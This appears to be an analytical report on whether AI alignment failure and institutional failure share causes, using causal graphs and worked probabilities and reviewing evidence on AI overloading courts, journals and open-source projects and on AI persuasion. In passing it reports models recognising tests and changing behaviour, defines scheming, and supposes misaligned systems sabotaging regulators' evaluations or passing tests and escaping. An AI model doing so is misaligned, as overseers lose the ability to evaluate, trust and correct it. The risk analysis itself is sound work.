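# Direct and common causes of joint failure in AI alignment and institutions

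## What are alignment difficulty and institutional failure, and what could link them?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave according to human intentions or values. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe combine a technical claim with a social one. The technical claim is that alignment is hard, so developers may build very capable systems with goals that nobody intended. The social claim is that governments, companies, courts, scientists and the press will respond too weakly or too late. Forecasters often expect both failures to occur together, for several possible reasons. AI might weaken the institutions that have to deal with it. Both failures might have an earlier common cause, such as a race between developers. Some forecasters may also simply be pessimistic about both technology and politics.

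### Difficulty and failure

AI companies do not yet have a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Part of the difficulty is measuring whether a model pursues those goals, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and change their behavior. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

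"Alignment is hard" can refer to alignment difficulty or alignment failure, and mixing the two causes much confusion. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend, which is a fact about the technology that we don't yet know. Alignment failure is an outcome in which developers build capable systems with unintended goals and people use them. Difficulty alone doesn't determine whether alignment fails, because developers might solve a hard problem or neglect an easy one.

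The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, draws a similar line. What he calls the "problem profile" is the set of technical facts that Nature has fixed, for example which training methods produce scheming (an AI system pretending to share its developers' aims while it pursues others). The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles that a civilization would survive, and this is largely up to people. The overall risk combines the two. If h stands for a possible problem profile, then

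P(failure) = Σ P(h) × P(failure | h), summed over every h.

Institutions act on the second factor. A statute can affect whether researchers learn which training methods produce scheming before developers need to know, although it cannot change which methods do. Suppose that some class of AI systems takes eight years of safety research to align, but developers can build such systems in five. Developers will then have them three years before anyone knows how to align them. If regulators delay the developers by four years, the research finishes first, even though the problem is just as difficult. Regulators could also forbid a design that is especially hard to inspect. This would steer developers toward a different alignment problem, without making the forbidden design any easier to align.

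Carlsmith describes the task as keeping a developer's "capability frontier" (the most powerful systems it has built) inside its "safety range" (the most powerful systems it could build safely). Technical research extends the range, while restraint holds back the frontier.

Catastrophe is not inevitable even outside the safety range. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats alignment as one of several barriers, because evaluation, governance and containment can each stop a misaligned system from causing a disaster. Catastrophe can also occur without misalignment, since a system that follows instructions accurately can help a person who wants to do harm.

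### What institutions have to do

Institutional failure means that governments, companies, courts, science and the press do not notice problems, make decisions or enforce rules in time to prevent serious harm from AI. Passing a good law after the harm has happened still counts as a failure.

The first step is noticing the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. The amount of material to review also makes danger harder to notice. Pistillo and colleagues report that at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

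Governments must then decide when to act. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Agencies also have limited staff and must choose which risks to study, and their choices differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

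A sound decision by one company or country may achieve little if its rivals carry on, so institutions must also coordinate. Carlsmith notes that each developer may worry about another gaining an advantage, which gives all of them a reason to take greater risks. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, considered governance bodies the only actors able to defuse such races efficiently. This view is plausible because a company has few ways of restraining its competitors.

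The last step is enforcement. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices law. Enforcement can fail even when noticing succeeds, as when evaluators correctly identify a dangerous system but the developer releases it anyway.

These tasks overlap with alignment research but do not replace it. Evaluators need technical methods, and researchers need time and funding that institutions can supply. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures rather than substitute for them. If that is right, each kind of work handles some of what the other misses, and the worst case is that both fail.

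### Correlation, common causes and intervention

Two events A and B are positively correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent (P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)). Advanced AI can arrive only once, so nobody can count how often the two failures coincide, and the probabilities here are degrees of belief. Calling the failures positively correlated means that learning of one failure should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the probability of the other.

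The philosopher Hans Reichenbach offered a general rule about correlations in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out as follows. If A and B are positively correlated, then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C causes both. In the last case C makes each of them more likely, and the correlation disappears once C is known:

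P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), and likewise when C is absent.

Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre troupe. The leading man is ill on 17% of nights, and so is the leading lady. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. They are ill together more often because they eat at the same restaurants, where the food is tainted on one night in ten, not because one infects the other. Tainted food gives each actor an 80% chance of illness, against 10% on other nights. Someone who knows whether the food was tainted learns nothing more about the leading lady's health from the leading man's.

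A causal graph is a drawing of such a structure. Each variable is a point, each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The causes with arrows into a variable are its parents. For the troupe the graph is

his illness ← tainted food → her illness.

Tainted food is a shared parent, or common cause. It is also a source of confounding, because an observer who didn't know about the restaurants might conclude that the leading man was infecting the leading lady.

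The difference matters in practice when somebody intervenes. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes P(y | x), the probability of y after seeing that X has the value x, from P(y | do(x)), the probability of y after somebody sets X to x. On the graph, an intervention erases the arrows into X, because the usual causes of X no longer determine its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* calls this "breaking" the arrows.

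Suppose the theatre manager sees that the leading man is ill. The chance that the leading lady is ill too rises from 17% to 43% (0.073 divided by 0.17), because his illness is evidence of bad food. Now suppose instead that a jealous understudy slips something into his tea. He is just as ill, but his illness is no longer evidence about the food, and her chance stays at 17%. Pearl's formula for a graph in which Z is the only common cause gives the same answer:

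P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17.

The first number in each product is her chance of illness given the state of the food, and the second is how common that state is on an ordinary night. Pearl stresses that no amount of passive observation can supply such answers without assumptions about which arrows exist.

Researchers have begun to apply these tools to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) assesses Bayesian networks, which are graphs of this sort with probabilities attached. They make causal structure explicit but become hard to compute as they grow, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities. Some simpler models, including some based on a cybersecurity risk framework, often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Such models will understate the chance of two failures occurring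 together if the failures share a cause.

Reichenbach's principle has apparent exceptions, and two of them matter for AI. One arises when the events are not fully distinct. A dart that lands in a small circle also lands in any larger circle around it, and this correlation needs no causal explanation. Similarly, if a forecaster treats every harmful misaligned system as proof that institutions failed, part of the correlation between misalignment and institutional failure comes from the definitions. The definition of institutional failure above has some of this problem because it refers to preventing harm. Forecasters can reduce the overlap by judging whether institutions noticed, decided and enforced in time, regardless of how the systems turned out.

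The other exception concerns trends. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so they correlate, apparently without any causal connection. AI has improved steadily for years, so any institutional trend that ran in one direction over the same period will correlate with AI progress, whether or not AI affected it.

### Four sources of the link

The simplest possible link is that AI capabilities directly weaken institutions, either through what the systems do or through what people do with them. For instance, human reviewers at AI companies face more machine-written work than they can read. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this forces them either to rubber-stamp the work or to hand the review to more AI systems. AI could also strengthen institutions. Carlsmith expects that advanced AI might significantly improve the general functioning of society, including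 its government and science, although he allows that it might degrade them.

Alternatively, a common cause could make both failures more likely. The usual candidates are short timelines (little time until AI reaches a given level of ability), a fast takeoff (a quick passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it) and racing between developers. All three leave safety researchers and legislators less time to do their work. Common causes also operate within alignment research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that safety techniques can share a weakness and so fail together.

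Each failure might also affect the other. A misaligned system that helps run an AI company could sabotage the evaluations that regulators rely on, so that alignment failure causes institutional failure. Conversely, a weak regulator may let a company release a system that further testing would have stopped. The sign of the effect is again uncertain, because a warning shot, meaning a visible AI failure short of catastrophe, could provoke a response that strengthens institutions.

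Finally, the link may lie in the forecasters. For example, a pessimist might give each failure an 80% probability and an optimist might give each 20%. If both consider the failures independent, the pessimist puts the chance of both at 64% and the optimist at 4%, for an average of 34%. But their average for each failure is 50%, which would imply only a 25% chance of both if the failures were independent. The averaged answers therefore show a correlation that neither forecaster believes in, and it comes from the difference in their general outlooks. The same thing can happen with a single forecaster whose temperament affects every answer. Published estimates often use a conditional chain, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each given the earlier ones, and any of these sources can introduce dependence between the steps.

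### Level effects, rate effects and races

The contrast between direct and common causes is less clean than it looks. Greater capability may weaken institutions, but it also makes alignment harder. Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become more difficult as models have learned to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Difficulty is therefore better thought of as a curve, showing how much work it takes to align a system at each level of ability. The curve is a fixed fact, and developers move along it as their systems improve. Drawn as a graph, this gives

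alignment failure ← AI capability → institutional failure.

That is the same shape as the theatre troupe's graph. AI capability is a direct cause of institutional failure and also a common cause of both failures, so "direct" and "common" both correctly describe the link.

It is more useful to ask which feature of AI development causes the harm. Harm is a level effect if it depends on how capable AI is, however long it took to get there, and a rate effect if it depends on how fast AI became that capable. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would be as bad if AI had reached the same ability over twenty years instead of two. A system that produces code faster than people can read it poses a problem of level, despite the speed involved, because it would still do so if the technology had taken decades to develop. The problem is one of rate when systems change faster than reviewers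 can learn to check them.

A race effect is harm that comes from competition between developers. It needs separate treatment because a company that fears its rivals has a reason to skip tests whether progress is fast or slow. Races also tend to speed up progress, so some of their harm is also a rate effect.

All of these effects appear in Pistillo and colleagues' account of how AI companies are handing over their own research to AI systems. The volume of machine output that overwhelms reviewers is mainly a level effect. Pistillo and colleagues also discuss the hypothesis that automated research could compress several years of progress into one, a rate effect that would leave whatever oversight remained with less time to contain a problem. Companies also face competitive pressure to remove human staff, who become the slowest part of the process, and this pressure is strongest when an early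 lead might become permanent.

How much of the harm is a rate effect and how much is a level effect depends heavily on whether institutions can adapt. If courts and agencies could learn to handle machine-written evidence within ten years, the damage done in the meantime is a rate effect, because slower progress would have given them those years to prepare. If they could never learn to handle it, the damage is a level effect, and slower progress would only postpone it.

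## Why does the cause of the link matter if the probabilities are the same?

Two analysts can agree on the probability of each failure and of both together, and still disagree about how to reduce the risk. This is because different causal graphs can produce the same probabilities, and the same intervention can have a different result in each.

### Three graphs, one set of probabilities

Suppose alignment failure (A) and institutional failure (I) each have a probability of 0.5, and the probability of both is 0.34, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. These numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates. They leave a probability of 0.16 for alignment failure alone, 0.16 for institutional failure alone and 0.34 for neither. Someone who learns that alignment has failed should therefore raise the probability of institutional failure from 0.5 to 0.68 (0.34 divided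 by 0.5).

In graph G1, a fast pace of development (F) causes both failures:

A ← F → I

The pace is fast with probability 0.5. Each failure has a probability of 0.8 if the pace is fast and 0.2 if it is slow, and the failures are independent once the pace is known. So

P(A and I) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34.

This is a pure rate effect, in which researchers and legislators run out of time.

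G2 has the same shape and numbers, but the common cause is a high level of capability (K). The effect depends only on that level, so it makes no difference how long capability took to reach it.

G3 has no common cause. Alignment failure itself damages institutions, for example through sabotaged evaluations:

A → I

Institutions fail with probability 0.68 if alignment fails and 0.32 if it does not. The probability that both fail is 0.5 × 0.68, which is again 0.34.

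The probabilities of A and I alone are not enough to tell these graphs apart. Reversing the arrow in G3, so that institutional failure causes alignment failure, would not change the probabilities either. Graphs that imply the same independencies among their variables form a "Markov equivalence class". Observed data can at best identify the class, as *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) explains, so Pearl's warning about passive observation applies here. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that almost all causal models have this problem.

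G1 and G2 each contain a common cause, and they also show that a policymaker needs to know what that cause is as well as the shape of the graph.

### Three interventions

Suppose that governments slow AI development, so that AI reaches the same capability later. In G1 this sets F to "slow". Each failure then has a probability of 0.2, and the probability of both falls to 0.04. The probabilities stay the same in G2, because the capability that does the damage still arrives, and in G3, because pace plays no part in it.

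Governments could instead shield institutions from AI's effects, so that neither a flood of machine-written material nor sabotage by AI systems makes them more likely to fail. In G2, this removes the arrow from K to I. Institutions then fail with probability 0.2 at any level of capability, and the probability of both failures drops to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. In G3, it removes the arrow from A to I, and the probability of both failures is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. Shielding has no effect in G1, because institutions there fail for lack of time rather than because of anything AI systems do.

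Now suppose researchers find a technique that halves the probability of alignment failure under every condition. In G1 and G2 the 0.8 becomes 0.4 and the 0.2 becomes 0.1, while in G3 the 0.5 becomes 0.25. The probability that both failures occur is then 0.17 in all three graphs. Institutional failure stays at 0.5 in G1 and G2 but falls to 0.41 in G3, where misaligned systems damage institutions and there are now fewer of them.

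| Intervention | Graph | P(A) | P(I) | P(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | G1, G2, G3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Slow the pace | G1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Slow the pace | G2, G3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Shield institutions | G1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Shield institutions | G2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shield institutions | G3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Halve alignment failure | G1, G2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
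| Halve alignment failure | G3 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

We can put a rough value on knowing the right graph. Suppose a government can choose only one of these interventions and considers the three graphs equally likely. Slowing the pace would leave an average probability of 0.24 that both failures occur, shielding institutions would leave 0.20, and halving alignment failure would leave 0.17, so the government should fund the alignment technique. If it knew the correct graph before choosing, it would slow the pace in G1 and shield institutions in G2 and G3, and the average would drop to 0.10. The ranking of the interventions means little, because the example makes slowing and shielding completely effective and the alignment technique only half effective. Real policies also often do several of these things at once.

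Slowing the pace in G2 can also look more effective than it is. A permanent cap on capability would help in G2 as much as a slower pace helps in G1, because it would hold K at "low". A delay has the same effect as a cap, but only while it lasts. Officials in a G2 world who slowed AI down for ten years might see ten quiet years and conclude that they had solved the problem when they had only postponed it.

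Risk estimates are therefore more useful when forecasters state which policy they assume. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes "business as usual" from a world with "pragmatic mitigations". One respondent thought catastrophe quite likely under business as usual, because misalignment would probably go undetected during the first critical period. With mitigations, the same respondent thought developers might avert it, and attributed much of the improvement to slower AI progress and to governance that forces companies to adopt basic security. The respondent thus gave some weight to the pace of progress as a cause, which a single overall probability would not have shown.

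### Lowering the risk and removing the correlation

A policy can make joint failure less likely without removing the correlation between the two failures, so whether it removes the correlation is a poor test of the policy. For example, halving the probability of alignment failure also halves the probability that both failures occur, but they remain correlated. In G1, the probability of both is then 0.17, compared with 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5) if they were independent. Someone who learned that alignment had failed would still put the probability of institutional failure at 0.68, as before.

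The correlation can also disappear while the risk rises. Suppose that in G1 a government orders every developer to go as fast as possible. The pace no longer varies, so the two failures are independent and their correlation is zero. Each failure now has a probability of 0.8, and the probability of both has nearly doubled to 0.64. A correlation is a clue about causes, and removing it is only worthwhile if doing so also makes the failures less likely.

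### Does a catastrophe take both failures or only one?

So far this report has measured risk by the probability of both failures, which is right only if a catastrophe requires both. There is a good case that it does, because safeguards can still stop a misaligned system, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues. In that case, alignment failure creates the danger, and institutional failure explains why the safeguards are missing.

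Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), apply similar reasoning to extinction risks in general. They describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past the response, and e the probability that it then overcomes resilience. Halving any one factor halves p. They therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve most often, and to spend on all three layers if the budget is large enough, because each layer becomes harder to improve as the cheap improvements run out.

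The two-failure version is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and the advice works for the alignment technique, which halves the first factor and leaves the second alone. But following it in G1 would lead us to underrate a slower pace, which reduces the first factor from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second from 0.68 to 0.2, so the product falls to less than an eighth of what it was. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, though they discuss "risk factors" that weaken several layers together. One of their examples is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes there, and the congestion removed a safeguard against collisions, because taxiing planes could no longer keep to a separate route from planes taking off.

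Other catastrophes may require only one failure. If a dictator uses perfectly obedient AI to seize power, institutions have failed but alignment has not. A misaligned system might also be so capable that even alert, well-run institutions could not contain it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk, similarly argues that many separate things must all go right for humanity to survive.

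If either failure is enough, the baseline risk in the example is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.66. Under independence it would be 0.75, so here the positive correlation lowers the risk. When failures cluster in the same possible futures, more futures contain no failure. This result is well known in reliability engineering. *STK3405*, Huseby and Dahl's lecture slides for a University of Oslo course, proves it for any number of components with a certain kind of positive dependence. Engineers who wrongly assume that such components are independent will underestimate the reliability of a series system, which stops working when any component fails, and overestimate that of a parallel system, which keeps working until every component has failed.

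The interventions look different by this measure too:

| Probability of at least one failure | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Slow the pace | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Shield institutions | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Halve alignment failure | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Shielding institutions in G3 cut the probability that both failures occur by more than half, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe here at 0.66. The shield only protects institutions in futures where alignment has failed, and those futures are catastrophes anyway. When a catastrophe required both failures, halving the probability of alignment failure gave the same result in every graph. Here it helps most in G3, where it also prevents some institutional failures.

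Most real systems are neither purely series nor purely parallel, as Huseby and Dahl point out, and AI risk is probably a mixture as well. Suppose that both failures together always cause a catastrophe, alignment failure alone does so with probability a, and institutional failure alone does so with probability b. Then

risk = P(both) + a × P(only A) + b × P(only I).

If the chance of each failure is fixed, a stronger correlation lowers the probabilities of "only A" and "only B" and raises the probability of "both", each by the same amount. It therefore raises the risk if a + b is less than 1 and lowers it if a + b is more than 1. The shield in G3 moves 0.18 of probability from "both" to "only A", so it reduces the risk by 0.18 × (1 − a). Someone who believes that no institution could contain a misaligned system (a = 1) should expect the shield not to reduce the risk at all.

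Whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe also affects what people can learn from imagined catastrophes. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) lists selection as a third source of correlation, besides direct and common causes. Selection arises when the sample depends on the variables. In the paper's example, obesity goes with higher mortality in the general population but may go with lower mortality among hospital patients, because an underweight patient is often seriously ill. AI scenarios pose the same problem. If either failure is enough, the probability of institutional failure is 0.76 among all catastrophes (0.5 divided by 0.66), but 0.68 among those in which alignment failed. A reader who knew only stories that end in disaster would think that each failure made the other less likely, although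 the opposite is true across all futures.

### If alignment is easy

People who work on AI risk disagree about how much institutions matter, and part of the disagreement is about what would happen if alignment turned out to be easy. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses a scale drawn up by his colleague Chris Olah. It compares the possible difficulty of alignment to that of the steam engine, the Apollo program and the P versus NP problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment is no harder than the steam engine if developers only need to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect. Failure would still be possible in that case, but he writes, "I don't expect us to fail there".

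Hubinger is much more worried about the Apollo level, which he thinks the evidence has not ruled out. People can still check what current models are doing by reading transcripts of their work. With a system smarter than its overseers, they may have no reliable way to tell whether its behavior is a problem. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Hubinger still considered this the crucial test and thought it had yet to come.

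Michael Dickens disagrees about the easy case in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine...*, an essay from around the start of 2026. He thinks "we likely still die" in that case, because governments and developers can't meet even that challenge unless they take extinction risk more seriously. He draws an analogy to Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769. Inventors had been improving steam pumps for seven decades, but pumps don't need brakes. Cugnot left brakes out of his vehicle and allegedly drove it into a wall. An equally simple oversight in the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could kill everyone before anyone could correct it.

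Dickens describes two ways this could happen. In one, safety methods that worked on a weaker model fail on its successor. A little tinkering would fix them, but the new model passes its evaluations and escapes before anyone does it. In the other, the leading developer knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work, perhaps because it fears a competitor will build one first.

Commenters on the essay objected that the first story describes one way for alignment to be hard. That seems right if the scale is meant to include the difficulty of succeeding on the first attempt, though in one reply the scale means total effort, however it is spent. Another commenter accepted that new problems could appear at any step but saw no argument that this was likely. Developers train many smaller systems before each larger one, which gives them practice that Cugnot never had. Dickens offhandedly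 estimates a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, so his "likely" depends heavily on the methods not carrying over.

These objections do not refute the second story, because the developer in it could have solved the problem and chose not to. The developer builds a misaligned superintelligence, so institutional failure leads to catastrophe by causing alignment to fail (the arrow runs from I to A), not by itself. Dickens and Hubinger disagree about how often institutions would fail to solve an easy problem, but even if Dickens is right, a catastrophe from misalignment could still require both failures.

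Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2023 that the case for expecting catastrophe rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment, and only on weak claims about society. He uses "deployment" to mean using powerful AI well enough to stop others from causing a disaster with it. One of the weak claims is that if fifty large AI companies could all use a dangerous system, at least one would. Another is that humanity does not reliably scale up its efforts to match the size and strangeness of a problem. Critics replied that deployment is largely a matter of regulation, competition and what companies choose to release. They are right under this report's definitions, because institutions make those decisions, so Bensinger's argument depends more on institutions than it first appears to.

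Bensinger's main point still holds after the relabeling. Nobody can call a response inadequate without some idea of what an adequate one would be, and he thinks the problem is so difficult that an adequate response would have to be far better than anything governments have managed before. Difficulty would then be a common cause, making alignment more likely to fail and ordinary institutional competence less likely to be enough. He also says he would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence arrived in 2055 instead of 2035. That is close to a rejection of G1, because it implies twenty more years would not change the outcome much.

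On a view like Bensinger's, the correlation has little effect on the probability that both fail. If institutions fall short of the standard with probability 0.95 and alignment fails with probability 0.5, the probability of both must lie between 0.45 and 0.50, whatever the causal graph. Even so, Bensinger counts uncertainty about how society will respond among his largest reasons for hope.

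## Do AI capabilities themselves weaken institutions?

A high level of AI capability could make institutions fail, as in graph G2, in several ways. Machine-written text can overwhelm the people who have to read it, chatbots can mislead voters, and professionals can lose skills they no longer practice. Regulators may be unable to evaluate the systems they oversee. In the longer run, governments and companies might stop needing people's work, and so stop answering to people.

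Much of the evidence shows only that AI has capabilities that could contribute to harm. A chatbot that changes people's minds damages an election only if somebody deploys it widely, opponents fail to counter it, and voters end up worse informed. Evidence of harm to an institution has to show that a court, agency or hospital does its job worse because of AI.

### Hartzog and Silbey's diagnosis

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025), by two law professors at Boston University, makes the most sweeping version of the claim. It calls AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. The paper uses "institution" to mean the shared norms and roles of a whole field, such as medicine, rather than a single organization, such as a hospital. It argues that AI's "affordances", the uses its design invites, undermine institutions in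 three ways.

One way AI can weaken institutions is by eroding their expertise. AI is cheap and looks accurate, so organizations under financial pressure give it work that people used to learn from. Staff get less practice, and know-how isn't passed on to their successors. This happens even when the AI is right. When it is wrong, someone also has to find and fix the errors.

AI also bypasses human decision-making. If software chooses which medical bills an insurer pays, a moral choice moves to the software's developers, and patients may never learn the reasons for it. There may also be nobody left in the process who could refuse. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to pass on a false warning of American missiles, as an example of a valuable refusal.

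Their last charge is that AI isolates people. Someone who consults a flattering chatbot instead of a colleague gets less practice at handling disagreement, which institutions need to adapt. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, notes that in most of these cases AI is working as intended, so the argument does not depend on misuse. If the argument is right, this is a clear case of direct causation.

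The evidence that AI capabilities themselves weaken institutions is uneven. On expertise, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. On isolation, they cite a study of people who had received "workslop", which is AI output that makes more work for the recipient. In that study, 54% of recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative, and 42% as less trustworthy. Both findings concern possible contributors to institutional decline rather than the decline itself. Two of their main legal examples, a tax bill that no official can explain and a prison sentence calculated by a machine, are hypothetical.

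They also cite real cases. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported that Elsa, an AI tool used in parts of the approval process, made up studies. In the Netherlands, an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. The Dutch case plainly harmed an institution, but the software was primitive by today's standards, so the case is weak evidence that greater capability does more damage. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021, which suggests that political accountability still worked, though much too late for the families.

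Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey with a question: "relative to what?" Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces his abstract, which objects that they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be. The proper comparison is with the same institutions without AI:

effect of AI = P(I | do(high capability)) − P(I | do(low capability)),

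where I is institutional failure, as before. If courts fail 30% of the people who need them without AI and 35% with it, the effect of AI is 5 percentage points, not 35. The effect could also be negative. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

Paul Horwitz, reviewing the exchange for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, thinks the decline of institutions began long before AI, which he calls an "accelerant." Public trust in institutions had been falling for years. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* revolted against the editor of the opinion pages, a department separate from theirs, and the publisher gave way. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles.

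His metaphor is consistent with two causal explanations. Weak institutions might both adopt AI carelessly and fail for other reasons, in which case careless adoption is mostly a symptom of weakness. Or AI might do extra damage wherever institutions are already weak. AI capabilities weaken institutions only in the second case, and a record of declining trust is not enough to distinguish the two.

Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions were already fragile. They also discuss proposals to use AI only where officials remain accountable and can check its work, but reply that such safeguards rarely survive when people are short of time or money. If so, the harm depends on incentives as well as the technology, which leaves institutions some choice. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, they and Rozenshtein discuss the case for AI tools built for particular institutions (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog,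 2026). If such tools avoid the harm, the problem lies in how organizations use general-purpose chatbots. Law schools once faced a similar choice, when commercial legal databases offered them discounts in return for training students on their products. Some universities built free public databases instead.

### Overload

Courts, agencies, journals and software projects all commit to reading what people send them. They could keep up because a plausible submission took effort to write, which limited how many they received. AI removes most of the writer's effort but less of the reader's, since somebody still has to check whether a cited case exists or a reported bug is real.

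A small increase in submissions can be enough to cripple an office that was coping. Suppose that it can handle an average of 10 submissions a week and that a of them arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and handling times, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (10 − a) weeks.

With 8 arrivals a week, a submission takes half a week. With 9.5 it takes two weeks, and with 9.9 it takes ten. Once arrivals exceed the 10 a week that the office can handle, the backlog grows without limit. The office then has to read less carefully, make it harder to submit, or let AI do some of the reading.

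Something like this happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in January 2026 that more than 15% of reports had been genuine in earlier years, but fewer than 5% were in 2025, as the project received many AI-written reports. Volunteers had to read at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from about 7. Stenberg ended the payments. This harmed an institution, though a small one, because the project gave up a method that had worked. But AI also helped curl. In 2025, a researcher using AI tools sent the project a long list of possible defects, which led to about 50 fixes.

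By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had logged hundreds of court cases in which somebody relied on material that AI had made up, such as invented citations. In most of them, the court caught the problem, though doing so took time. More seriously, in 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from their own staff's use of AI.

AI may be helping to fill scientific journals with weak papers. Suchak and colleagues (*PLOS Biology*, 2025) counted papers that used one large American health survey to link a single factor to a disease. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Many had serious statistical flaws. Suchak and colleagues suspected that AI was helping companies mass-produce papers, but they could not show how many AI had written.

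Flooding agencies with comments does not require capable AI, however. American regulators received 22 million comments on internet rules in 2017, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple automated software. Language models make fakes harder to spot because they can word each one differently, but agencies were already vulnerable and could have required proof of identity years ago.

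### Persuasion and shared evidence

Persuasion is the best-measured part of the problem. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive models moved opinion by more than 10 points, and about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

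A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved people by about 3 points more than the message did.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, which suggests that persuasion is not a simple level effect. Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the leading ones would be more persuasive by 1.6 points, and one trained with a hundred times by 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but that OpenAI had post-trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

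Telling models to supply facts and evidence mattered more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Under that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under others. The researchers also built a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to limit AI persuasion.

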